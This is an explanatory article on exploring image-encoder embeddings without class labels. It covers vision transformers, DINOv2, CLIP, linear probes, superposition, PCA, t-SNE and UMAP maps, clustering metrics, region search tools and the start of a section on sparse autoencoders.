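# Exploring an image model's embedding space without class labels

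## Image embeddings, class labels and what "label-free" means

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training gives pictures with similar content similar embeddings, so a program can search, sort or classify photographs by arithmetic on the embeddings, without going back to the pixels. But a person reading an embedding of, say, 384 decimals would learn almost nothing about what the picture shows.

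For years, researchers have usually judged an encoder with a test that uses class labels. They fit a simple classifier to the embeddings of over a million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, then count how often it picks the right class for new ones. A good score means that the embeddings hold the information needed to tell those classes apart, but it doesn't show what else they hold. More recently, researchers have started with the embeddings alone, looked for groups, directions or recurring patterns, and only then asked what a person would call them. People call this approach label-free, though often one step uses no labels and another does.

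### From a picture to a set of vectors

Most current encoders are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the network design behind language models, classifies images well when it receives them as a sequence of square patches. Cutting a W × H pixel image into patches of P × P pixels gives N = WH/P² patches, so a 256 × 256 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 256. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds one more vector, the class token (written CLS), which doesn't correspond to any patch. Each of the network's layers then updates every vector with a weighted mix of the others, and by the last layer the class token contains information from the whole image.

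The final vector at the class token is the image embedding, and the final vectors at the patch positions are the patch embeddings. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the encoder DINOv2 that outputs 261 vectors of 768 numbers for each image: one for the class token, 256 for the patches and four for "registers". Registers are extra tokens that hold no patch and make the patch embeddings less noisy.

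To compare two embeddings, people usually measure the angle between them. The cosine similarity of vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

the sum of the products of their coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Suppose an encoder gave only two numbers per image: (3, 4) for one photograph of a beach, (4, 3) for another beach and (−4, 3) for a circuit board. All three vectors have length 5. The two beaches score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the first beach and the circuit board score (−12 + 12)/25 = 0. Doubling the second beach to (8, 6) changes nothing, since 48/(5 × 10) is again 0.96. Only direction counts.

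An image embedding suits questions about whole pictures. A patch embedding corresponds to a location in the image, so a program can highlight the patches where a pattern occurs. The location is only approximate, because every layer mixes information between patches, and long training can blur it further. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found that the cosine similarity between the class token and the patches rose gradually during training. Accuracy on ImageNet classes kept rising, but accuracy at outlining objects fell after roughly 200,000 steps. They corrected this with an extra loss, Gram anchoring, which pulls the similarities among an image's patches back towards those of an earlier checkpoint.

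### What the encoders learn from

In supervised training, somebody has assigned each image a class. A classification layer on top of the class token scores every class, and training adjusts the whole network so that the correct class scores highest. The list of classes is fixed before training starts. The standard ImageNet task has 1,000 classes, and JFT-300M, a proprietary collection with noisy labels, has 18,291. If an encoder trained this way has a direction for "golden retriever", the most likely reason is that it had to learn to recognize that class.

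Self-supervised training uses images alone. In *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same picture. Each copy converts its class token into probabilities over a large set of learned "prototypes", and the loss −Σ p_t log p_s shrinks as the student's probabilities p_s approach the teacher's p_t. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. A second loss trains the student to match the teacher's output at patches hidden from the student. Neither loss uses class labels or captions. DINOv3 keeps both losses, scales the network to 6.7 billion parameters and then distils it into smaller models.

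Labels still influenced the choice of training images. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues used all of ImageNet-22k, the larger collection of 14 million images, and searched a pool of web images for close neighbours of ImageNet photographs. Together, these make up 112.0 million of the 142.1 million training images, or 79 per cent. Another million were found by searching for neighbours of images in ADE20K, a set of scenes with outlined objects that researchers also use to test discovered features. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues used clustering to reduce about 17 billion Instagram images to 1.689 billion, added images retrieved using seed datasets, and used only ImageNet-1K images in a tenth of the training batches.

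To test how much the selection matters, Oquab and colleagues trained the same network on a random sample of the web images. The accuracy of a classifier predicting ImageNet classes from the embeddings dropped only slightly, from 85.8 to 83.3 per cent. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, it dropped from 73.9 to 59.4 per cent. So an encoder can separate most ImageNet classes even if ImageNet wasn't used to select its training images, but using ImageNet for selection noticeably improves accuracy on hard cases.

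Image-text encoders learn from captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on them. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) introduced SigLIP, which classifies each pairing as true or false separately instead of comparing pairings across the batch. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) extended it to many languages and improved its patch embeddings.

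Although captions are not class labels, people choose the words in them, and a great many captions name the thing shown. Radford and colleagues also collected their image-caption pairs with 500,000 search queries, which included every entry of WordNet, the dictionary-like database from which ImageNet takes its classes. They remark that earlier researchers had called training on captions unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. "Label-free" can cause the same confusion. The term is useful only in a narrow sense, meaning that the stage under discussion uses no ground-truth class labels. CLIP's training is label-free in that sense, even though it uses language throughout.

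### ImageNet-1K and the linear probe

ImageNet-1K is the thousand-class subset that the yearly ImageNet competition made standard. It has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that ImageNet follows the hierarchy of WordNet, which groups English words into sets of synonyms, so "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine are separate classes. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), automatic tools first labeled each web image based on its source, and crowd workers then only confirmed whether the object was there, without being offered alternative labels. An ImageNet label therefore records a "yes" to one question about an image and falls far short of describing it.

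Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe to study the layers inside a network. It has since become the standard examination for whole encoders. The encoder stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. It turns each image into an embedding x with d numbers, and the probe computes a score for every class:

s = Wx + b.

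W is a table with one row per class and d columns, and b holds one number per class. Each row of W is a direction in the embedding space, and a class scores high when x points along its row. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j). Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The loss is 0.22 when the correct class has probability 0.8 and 4.6 when it has probability 0.01. Top-1 accuracy is the share of validation images for which the correct class has the highest score.

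For the largest DINOv2 model, d is 1,536, so the probe has about 1.5 million weights, compared with 1.1 billion parameters in the encoder. Oquab and colleagues fitted a probe for every combination of 13 learning rates, one or four output layers, and the class token with or without the average of the patch embeddings. Following common practice, they reported the highest validation accuracy among these 52 probes, which was 86.5 per cent. They also mention that developers of most self-supervised methods had used ImageNet validation accuracy as a debugging signal, so the labels had guided the design of encoders that never trained on them. Researchers disagree about how much such a score reveals about an encoder.

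### Confirmation and discovery

A linear probe has one row for each class, fitted to examples that a person has labelled. It cannot score a concept that has no labelled examples. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) base their case on this limitation in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They argue that probes are good at confirmation, which means testing a concept that somebody has specified. By discovery, they mean finding factors that have no name yet, such as a bodily feature that separates two subspecies and that no biologist has catalogued. A probe trained on pictures with dorsal fins marked can show that fins are easy to read from the embeddings, but it will never reveal an unnoticed pattern next to the fin.

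Fitting probes for ten thousand concepts, or for all of WordNet, would cover much more, but still only concepts that people had listed beforehand. Each concept also needs its own labelled examples, which a scientist with a new collection of images tends to lack.

The alternative is a sparse autoencoder, the method that Stevens and colleagues favour. This small network learns to rebuild each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large set. It needs only embeddings, and a person tries to name the directions afterwards. Starting without labels does not mean that the method finds patterns no one has named. Stevens and colleagues check the directions against object classes and fish anatomy that experts already know, and they present the work as validation of an instrument, not as a biological discovery. A pattern with no name could not be checked this way, because no labels exist for it.

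### Why single coordinates are hard to read

Looking at the pictures that score highest on one coordinate of the embedding tends to be a poor way to find unnamed structure, because a single coordinate, or a single neuron inside the network, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such coordinates and neurons polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of *InceptionV1*, an older vision network.

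The leading explanation has two parts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction, and an embedding is roughly a sum of such directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present. The superposition hypothesis adds that there are many more of these directions than the space has dimensions. Fel and colleagues put both into one definition. An embedding a with d numbers satisfies it if a = zD, where D is a dictionary of c directions of length 1 and z lists their weights, under three conditions:

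- c is much larger than d;
- the directions are nearly orthogonal, so that |D_i · D_j| stays below a small ε for any two of them;
- at most k of the weights differ from zero, with k far smaller than c.

In their study of DINOv2, d is 768, and they set c to 32,000 and k to 8. The values of c and k are settings of their method, not a count of what the encoder contains.

When there are more concepts than dimensions, a single coordinate can respond to several concepts. For example, three concepts can be placed in two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another, with "striped" along (1, 0), "furry" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "wet" along (−0.5, −0.87). A picture that is only striped gets (1, 0), and one that is both furry and wet gets (−1, 0). The first coordinate responds to all three concepts, so no single name fits it. A picture with all three gets (0, 0), the same as a picture with none. But if pictures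 rarely have more than one of the three, the direction of the vector nearly always identifies the right concept, which is why the condition on sparsity matters. With more dimensions, it is far easier to fit in many concepts with little overlap, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves, for a formal version of the linear hypothesis, that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

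There is also no general reason for concepts to line up with individual coordinates. CLIP's loss depends only on cosine similarities, and rotating all its image and text embeddings together changes the coordinates without changing those similarities.

All this is still a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over from their toy networks to real ones but were much less sure that the detailed geometry would, and Fel and colleagues report signs that sparse directions do not capture all of DINOv2's structure. The hypothesis explains why people who explore embeddings look for a dictionary of directions instead of reading coordinates one at a time.

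### Four places where labels can enter

Whether an exploration counts as label-free depends on the stage, and there are four to keep apart.

1. Training the encoder. A supervised encoder gets a class for every image, CLIP and SigLIP get captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 get neither, though ImageNet helped to decide which pictures they trained on.
2. Finding structure. A linear probe needs labels here. Maps, clusters and sparse autoencoders do not, although the images may still come from a labelled collection: Stevens and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet-1K images and left the labels aside.
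3. Choosing and naming what is shown. Someone has to decide which of several thousand directions to display and what to call them. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, a web essay on a small DINOv3 model, some of the displayed directions carry the names "barber chair", "triumphal arch" and "entertainment center". All three are also ImageNet-1K classes, which makes it hard to say how independent of the labels the naming was.
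4. Evaluating. Labels that researchers held back until this point can serve as an answer key. Stevens and colleagues use the 150 object classes of ADE20K in this way.

Using labels at the fourth stage does not weaken a claim that a method found its structure unaided, but using them at the third can more easily mislead a reader. For example, Stevens and colleagues illustrate "head", "dorsal fin" and "eye" with the directions, out of 16,384 candidates, that best fit the labels for those body parts. This is a fair way to test whether such directions exist, but examples chosen this way don't show what a typical direction looks like.

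## Maps, similarity search and clusters

The simplest ways to explore a collection of photographs with an encoder need only the stored embeddings. A program can flatten the embeddings into a two-dimensional map, find the photographs closest to a chosen one, or divide the collection into groups. These methods are much older than DINOv2 or CLIP, so people in other fields have had time to learn how the results can mislead.

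### Flattening the space with PCA

A projection turns each embedding into a point on a page. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping the directions along which the embeddings differ most. After subtracting the average embedding from each of the n embeddings, PCA computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ.

For any direction w of length 1, the variance of the embeddings along w is wᵀCw, where C is their covariance matrix. The direction with the highest variance, w₁, is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue, and w₂ is the direction with the highest variance among those perpendicular to w₁. An image with embedding x goes at the point (w₁ · x, w₂ · x). In a three-dimensional space with eigenvalues of 6, 3 and 1, the map would keep (6 + 3)/10 = 9/10 of the variance.

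A PCA map only leaves directions out, so two images are always at least as far apart in the embedding space as they are on the map. Images that are close together on the map may still be far apart in the embedding space, because they may differ along a direction that the map omits.

How much PCA omits depends on the data. In their review of projection methods, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) found that two components captured 49.1 per cent of the variance in preprocessed gene activity from mouse brain cells. For 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, encoded by a language model as vectors of 768 numbers, two components captured only 6.6 per cent, and the PCA map was a blur with no useful structure. Image embeddings resemble the paragraphs more than the cells, since they too are vectors of hundreds of numbers produced by a large network.

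### Keeping only the neighbours: t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE and UMAP sacrifice most distances in order to keep the closest images together. t-SNE begins by turning distances between embeddings into probabilities. For image i, the probability of picking image j as a neighbour is

p_{j|i} = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{l≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_l‖² / 2σ_i²).

The width σ_i varies from image to image, so that every image has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets. Averaging p_{j|i} with p_{i|j} and dividing by n gives one number p_ij for each pair. t-SNE then places a point y_i on the page for each image and computes a similar number from distances on the page:

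q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹.

Finally it moves the points, a little at a time, to reduce Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij). Separating two true neighbours increases this loss a lot, because p_ij is large and q_ij becomes small. For two points that were not close in the original space, p_ij is almost zero. The optimization pushes them apart, but the loss hardly depends on whether they end up at the right distance.

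UMAP builds a graph by linking each image to its k nearest neighbours, with heavier links to closer neighbours. When two images link to each other, it merges the two links into one. It then lays the graph out on the page by repeatedly pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen points apart. De Bodt and colleagues describe both t-SNE and UMAP as balancing attraction and repulsion. UMAP's attraction is stronger, which makes its clusters tighter and more pronounced. Other differences between the two methods, such as how they weight the links, matter little.

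Both methods did far better than PCA on the Wikipedia paragraphs. They produced many clusters with recognizable topics, such as video games and mathematics, and t-SNE split some topics further, for example into individual countries. But the layout depends on where the points start, so two runs can differ. The standard versions of both methods also lack a rule for placing a photograph added later. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) attribute misuse of these maps to the lack of such a rule and supply one that covers every possible input.

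### Which distances mean something

*Ptolemy* (2026), which arranges pieces of data analysis on a UMAP map, ranks the ways of reading the map by how far a user can trust them. Closeness between near neighbours is reliable, and so is cluster membership, because clusters are defined by closeness. A long distance supports the conclusion that two items are unrelated, but never that they are twice as unrelated as another pair. An item's position on the page means nothing because the axes are arbitrary.

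That ranking rates clusters too highly. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that strongly separated data and almost unseparated data can produce exactly the same well-clustered t-SNE map. The formula for p_{j|i} shows how this can happen. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose images in the same group are at distance 1 and images in different groups are at distance 2, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 96 makes them 97 and 100, and the distances become 9.85 and 10. The groups are now barely separated, but the map is the same. Distances in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal, so this can matter in practice. The paper also describes an attack that breaks up the clusters on a map by moving as few as one data point.

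Maps can also cut a continuous range into pieces. In tests on developing brain cells, *EmbedOR* (2025) found that t-SNE broke a continuous path of development into fragments, and UMAP did so even more. De Bodt and colleagues similarly warn that on maps of human genetic data, a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. With photographs, a gradual change from open field to dense forest could appear as two separate kinds of scene.

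One way to measure distortion is neighbourhood preservation. Let N_k(i) be the k nearest neighbours of image i in the embedding space and M_k(i) its k nearest neighbours on the map. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

NP(k) = (1/nk) Σ_i |N_k(i) ∩ M_k(i)|.

If a photograph keeps six of its ten nearest neighbours on the map, its share is 0.6. Placing 50,000 images at random would give an average of about 0.0002 for k = 10. De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that t-SNE was best on local measures like this one, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which aims to preserve all distances, were best on global ones. A map can score highly and still exaggerate the gaps between groups. For example, if two groups of eleven images have a distance of 1 between images in the same group and 1.01 between images in different groups, every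 image's ten nearest neighbours belong to its own group. A map with a huge empty space between the groups therefore still gets a perfect score.

Analysts often read too much into these maps. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and interviewed researchers who had used such methods. They report that practitioners frequently use the maps to study how clusters relate, although distances between clusters are often wrong. On two-dimensional data, where the correct picture is known, they show that t-SNE and UMAP separate the clusters well but distort distances, and that the less common densMAP and UMATO preserve distances better. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that PCA was much more common than t-SNE or UMAP in biology, chemistry, physics and business. It also found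 that people often used projections to confirm ideas as well as to find them, in ways that could lead to spurious conclusions.

A partial remedy is to make several maps and show where they disagree. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) takes the median of many projections, or perturbs the data slightly before each run, so analysts can see which patterns are unstable. A pattern that appears in every run could still be an error the method makes each time, so agreement between runs is weaker evidence than a check in the original embedding space.

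De Bodt and colleagues still consider maps useful. They compare them to microscopes, which help people notice something unexpected that a separate test must then confirm. For example, duplicated samples and wrong labels can stand out on a map, and anyone can verify them by opening the files.

### Searching from a photograph or a marked region

Nearest-neighbour search computes the cosine similarity between a query embedding and every stored embedding, then shows the images with the highest scores. It uses all the coordinates, so it avoids the distortion that comes from flattening the embeddings into a map. With CLIP, the query can also be a sentence, because the text encoder places sentences in the same space as images.

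A whole-image search doesn't show which part of the picture produced the match. Ulrich and Fong's *Interactive Visual Feature Search* introduces Visual Feature Search, a tool that lets the user paint over a region and search for similar regions elsewhere. It works with any encoder that keeps a grid of vectors, including vision transformers. The program shrinks the painted area to a mask on the grid, crops the grid to that area and joins the vectors inside it into one query vector. It then slides the same mask across every image in the collection, builds a vector of the same length at each position, and ranks the positions by cosine similarity. Because the vectors are joined in a fixed order, a match needs similar content in a similar arrangement.

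The computation is fast enough for interactive use. With features from ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, the tool searched 50,000 images in 0.26 seconds on an ordinary cloud graphics processor. The limit is storage, since features for about 100,000 images take up roughly 9.3 gigabytes and the search slows down when a collection is too large for the processor's memory.

Ulrich and Fong used the tool to compare what different networks treat as similar. Given a photograph of a mosque, a network trained on ImageNet classes retrieved other mosques, but given a sketch of one, it retrieved images with a similar texture. A network trained without labels on pictures that contained no people still retrieved other faces when they marked a face. They also tried a chest X-ray classifier on an image from a patient with an enlarged heart. When they marked the heart, other patients with the condition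 tended to score higher than patients without it, but when they marked a lung, the two groups' scores were virtually identical. They used the diagnoses only to interpret the results, not to run the search.

These cases are suggestive, but Ulrich and Fong call the tool qualitative and recommend pairing it with quantitative analysis. A search always returns something, even if nothing in the collection is a good match, and similarity scores from different encoders are not comparable. In the face example, the network trained on ImageNet photographs generally gave higher similarities than the one trained without pictures of people, though both found faces. The user also has to choose a starting point, so a search can show what else resembles a puzzling patch of bark only after someone has noticed the patch.

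### Refitting PCA to a marked region

A marked region can also change the projection. People often apply PCA to an image's patch embeddings and show the first three components as red, green and blue, so that similar patches get similar colours. Large differences, such as the one between an animal and its background, take up most of the three colours, and finer differences disappear.

Jamzad, Srikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *P3CA*, fit PCA only to the patches inside a region that the user marks, and then apply the resulting directions to the whole image. With Ω as the set of marked patches and u_p as patch embedding p, centred and normalized with the region's own statistics, the covariance matrix becomes

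C_Ω = (1/(|Ω| − 1)) Σ_{p∈Ω} u_p u_pᵀ.

Its top three eigenvectors supply the colours. If the user marks the whole image, the method is ordinary PCA again.

Jamzad and colleagues encoded a photograph of puppies with DINOv3 and found that ordinary PCA separated the dogs from the background but mixed up the parts of the face. When they marked a region, the variance within it rose to 8.39 times what ordinary PCA showed for an ear, 11.26 times for the muzzle and nose, and 13.56 times for the broader face. These gains are weak evidence because the method picks the directions that vary most in the marked region and scales them by that region's spread, and both steps raise the ratio.

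Jamzad and colleagues tested the projections on tissue from nine patients with colorectal cancer. They fixed the projections, described each patch by its three coordinates alone, and trained a simple classifier with labels from eight patients to label the ninth. For patch embeddings from the pathology encoder GigaPath, balanced accuracy on cancerous tissue rose from 69.07 per cent with ordinary PCA to 85.71 per cent with a projection fitted to a suitable region. For smooth muscle, it rose from 49.19 per cent, no better than guessing between two options, to 84.04 per cent with a projection fitted to a different region. The projection fitted to the region that had helped with cancer gave only 48.35 per cent on muscle. The embeddings therefore contained information for identifying both tissues that the ordinary PCA projection left out.

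Marking a region uses no class labels, but it relies on a person's judgement about where to look. Directions that bring out one region can also make differences elsewhere harder to see. The colours are coordinates in one fitted projection, so red in one map may be unrelated to red in another.

### Dividing a collection into groups

Clustering gives each image a group number instead of a position. The best-known method, k-means, chooses k centres μ_1, …, μ_k and assigns each image i to a group c(i) so as to minimize

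J = Σ_i ‖x_i − μ_{c(i)}‖².

K-means alternates between assigning every embedding to the nearest centre and moving every centre to the average of its assigned embeddings, until the assignments stop changing. If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2cos(a, b), so grouping by distance and grouping by cosine similarity give similar clusters.

The user has to choose k, and J cannot guide the choice, because the lowest possible J never rises as k grows and reaches zero when each image is its own group. Often no single k is right, since the same photographs divide sensibly into animals and plants, into dogs and cats, or into breeds. k-means also works poorly when groups differ greatly in spread. *SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022) addresses this by making many more clusters than it needs and then merging them with a method that follows the links between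 neighbouring centres.

Density-based clustering doesn't require the user to choose the number of clusters, k. In its basic form, the user picks a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. An image with enough neighbours within the radius counts as dense, and dense images within the radius of one another join the same cluster. An image that is not within the radius of any dense image is noise. HDBSCAN, a popular refinement, tries all radii and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of them, so it can find tight and loose clusters in the same collection. The user still sets a minimum cluster size, which affects how many clusters appear.

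### Judging clusters with and without labels

The silhouette score needs no labels. For image i, let a_i be its average distance to the other images in its cluster and b_i its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The score is

s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i),

averaged over all images. An image with a_i = 2 and b_i = 5 scores 0.6. With the two distances swapped it scores −0.6 and probably belongs in the other cluster. A high average means compact, separate clusters, which may or may not match anything a person would recognize.

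Adjusted mutual information (AMI) compares a clustering V with class labels U, so labels enter at the evaluation stage. The mutual information MI(U, V) measures how much knowing an image's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. On its own it rewards splitting, because a cluster with only one image in it always determines the class. AMI subtracts the value that chance would give:

AMI = (MI(U, V) − E[MI]) / (mean(H(U), H(V)) − E[MI]).

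E[MI] is the expected mutual information for random groupings with the same sizes, and H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain an assignment is. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random grouping. If every image forms its own cluster, E[MI] equals MI(U, V), so the score is 0.

### Clustering photographs that the encoder has never seen

Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, used these measures to test how well clusters match labels on 26 datasets. They compared encoders trained with class labels to encoders trained without them, all on ImageNet-1K images. They left out DINOv2 because its training images overlap with too many of the test sets. They tuned the clustering methods on ImageNet data only, then applied them unchanged to the other datasets.

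The table gives the average difference in AMI, in percentage points. It leaves out MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images, which clusters poorly without fine-tuning. The last column shows the results after Lowe and colleagues fine-tuned the self-supervised encoders on ImageNet classes.

| Images to cluster | Self-supervised compared with supervised | Change after further training on ImageNet classes |
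|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with classes within ImageNet's range | −9.8 | +11.1 |
| ImageNet classes as sketches, art or with altered backgrounds | −7.5 | +8.1 |
| Similar photographs with new classes | −10.7 | +11.0 |
| Very different images, such as satellite photographs, tumour tissue and digits | +4.1 | −5.8 |

Training on class labels helps when the new collection resembles ImageNet. For collections that differ a lot from it, encoders trained without labels did better on average, though the advantage was modest and the encoders tested were much smaller in scale than DINOv2.

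Clusters can be good even when they agree poorly with labels. On photographs of house numbers, Lowe and colleagues noticed that the clusters followed the colour and font of the digits instead of the digit in the centre. Such a grouping gets a low AMI score, although a person might find it sensible. The clusters were weak on fine distinctions, however. On a collection of 10,000 plant and animal species, they agreed well with broad divisions such as kingdom but explained at most 10 per cent of the uncertainty about species.

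HDBSCAN came last among the clustering methods, largely because it often marked half the images as noise, which the evaluation treated as one big cluster. A user who wants a few clean groups to look at might still prefer it. Agglomerative clustering, which starts with single images and keeps merging the closest groups, did best when it was given the true number of classes, which is itself information from the labels.

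Most clustering methods did better when Lowe and colleagues first used UMAP to reduce the embeddings to between 5 and 200 dimensions. Silhouette scores in the reduced space also correlated with AMI across many datasets and encoders, so Lowe and colleagues suggest the silhouette as a substitute for AMI when no labels exist. This evidence supports using the score to compare encoders more than to judge a particular group of photographs. Because UMAP can distort the gaps between groups, a high score cannot show that any one cluster is real. Lowe and colleagues advise checking against a small labelled sample, and a year later de Bodt and colleagues still thought that clustering after UMAP needed more validation.

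*Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić, 2024) introduces TURTLE, a method that groups images by searching for a labelling that a linear classifier could learn easily. A small model assigns each image to a group, and a linear classifier for each encoder learns to predict these groups from that encoder's embeddings. The model then adjusts the groups to lower the classifiers' error. Gadetsky and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, this favours groups with a wide margin between them. An extra term rewards spreading the images over many groups, because a labelling that put them all in one group would be trivially easy to learn.

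Using embeddings from both CLIP and DINOv2, *TURTLE* found groups that matched ImageNet's classes for 72.9 per cent of images, 5.5 points more than the best earlier unsupervised result. Oquab and colleagues reported a probe trained with labels on DINOv2 embeddings that scored 13.6 points higher than *TURTLE*. On 15 of 26 datasets, *TURTLE* also beat CLIP's own classifier, which receives the class names as text. But its accuracy varied widely between datasets. With a smaller CLIP model, it was 99.7 per cent on flowers and 32.6 per cent on car models, where methods that used the class names reached 57 to 62 per cent.

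The method, which Gadetsky and colleagues call fully unsupervised, finds groups without labelled images but needs to know the number of classes. It also relies on embeddings from CLIP, which learned from captions, and DINOv2, whose training images were chosen with ImageNet as a guide. The method doesn't name its groups, so the evaluation uses labels to match them to classes. Across the 26 datasets, its accuracy with CLIP embeddings alone had a correlation of 0.87 with that of a linear probe trained on labels. Where a probe does well, groups close to the human classes can often be found without labels, at least when the number of classes is known.

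### Two browsers for embedding maps

*Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Apple for browsing embeddings that combines a map, search and clustering. It accepts text or images, computes embeddings with a model of the user's choice, and places them on the map with UMAP. It finds clusters from the density of points on the map and labels them automatically. Selecting a point brings up its nearest neighbours, and charts beside the map let the user filter by other information, such as date or place. On a laptop it drew 4 million points at 60 frames per second.

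Speed matters for exploration, but the clusters need care because they are computed from the two-dimensional map, so any false gap that UMAP introduces can produce a labeled cluster. De Bodt and colleagues annotated a map of Wikipedia in nearly the same way and warned that such clusters describe only what is visible on the map and should not be used in later analysis. Ren and colleagues measured drawing speed and compared their tool's features with those of others, but left a user study for later, so it is unknown how often people read too much into the labels.

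*AEye* (Grötschla, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2024) displays an image collection as a map of the photographs themselves. It computes CLIP embeddings, stores them for search, and uses UMAP to position each image on the map. Because 100,000 photographs would not fit on a screen, it divides the map into square tiles and clusters the images in each with k-means. At first the user sees only the images closest to the cluster centres. Zooming in halves the width of the tiles and adds more images, while those already on screen stay where they are. Typing a query such as "a dog with a horse" takes the user to the closest match.

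This gives a quick overview, but only of typical images. An odd photograph far from every centre may appear only after much zooming, even though people cleaning up a collection often want to find odd photographs. Grötschla and colleagues describe how a hypothetical practitioner could use *AEye* to discover rare categories and labelling errors in a set of 163,000 images. They chose UMAP partly because they expected it to preserve global structure, but global structure is the least reliable part of a UMAP layout.

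### One position and one group for each image

A photograph of a dog beside a horse may be close to photographs of both dogs and horses. An embedding space with hundreds of dimensions has room for both relationships, but a map gives the photograph one position. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (2026) shows a case in which UMAP placed an item in only one of its two neighbourhoods, with no sign of the other. It proposes splitting such items into several points. Standard clustering has the same limitation, since it must group the photograph with the dogs, with the horses or, if there are enough such photographs, with other pairs of animals.

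Whole-image search also mixes an image's contents. Lowe and colleagues tested this with objects cut out of ImageNet photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. When the backgrounds came from images of the same class, clusters from MoCo-v3, a self-supervised transformer, had an AMI of 65 per cent. With random backgrounds, the figure dropped to 44. An earlier version of DINO dropped less, from 73 to 61. They suggest that most self-supervised encoders do not separate an object from its surroundings in the embedding.

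Huang and colleagues cut each image into segments, encode each segment separately and cluster the segments, so sky, road and wall in one street scene can go to different groups. But each segment still goes to only one group, even if it has several visual properties, like a piece of a zebra's neck that is both striped and furry.

In the dictionary equation a = zD, k-means represents each embedding by a single entry, its cluster centre, with a weight of 1. PCA can combine directions, but it can't have more directions than the space has dimensions, and nearly every image has nonzero weights on all of them. Researchers therefore use both methods as baselines for sparse autoencoders.

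## Splitting embeddings into features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe a patch of a zebra's neck with one direction for stripes and another for fur. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats SAEs, k-means and PCA as ways to find weights Z and a dictionary D whose product ZD is close to the table of embeddings. The methods differ in their constraints, and an SAE allows each embedding only a few nonzero weights, all positive. It computes these weights with a small neural network, so it can train in batches on collections too large to process at once.

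### From an embedding to activations and back

The network has an encoder and a decoder. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, apply this version to patch embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2:

h_i = w_i · (x − b) + c_i

z_i = max(0, h_i)

x̂ = b + Σ_i z_i d_i

For each feature i, the encoder subtracts an offset b from the embedding x, takes the dot product with a learned vector w_i and adds a constant c_i to get a score h_i. The ReLU function, max(0, h), turns negative scores into zero, and the result z_i is the feature's activation. The decoder multiplies each direction d_i in the dictionary by its activation z_i, sums the results and adds b back. Its output x̂ is a reconstruction of x.

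Training adjusts w, c, d and b to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, adds λ to the loss for every unit of activation. Without this penalty, the network could use thousands of features for every embedding. Training requires no class labels because the target is the embedding itself.

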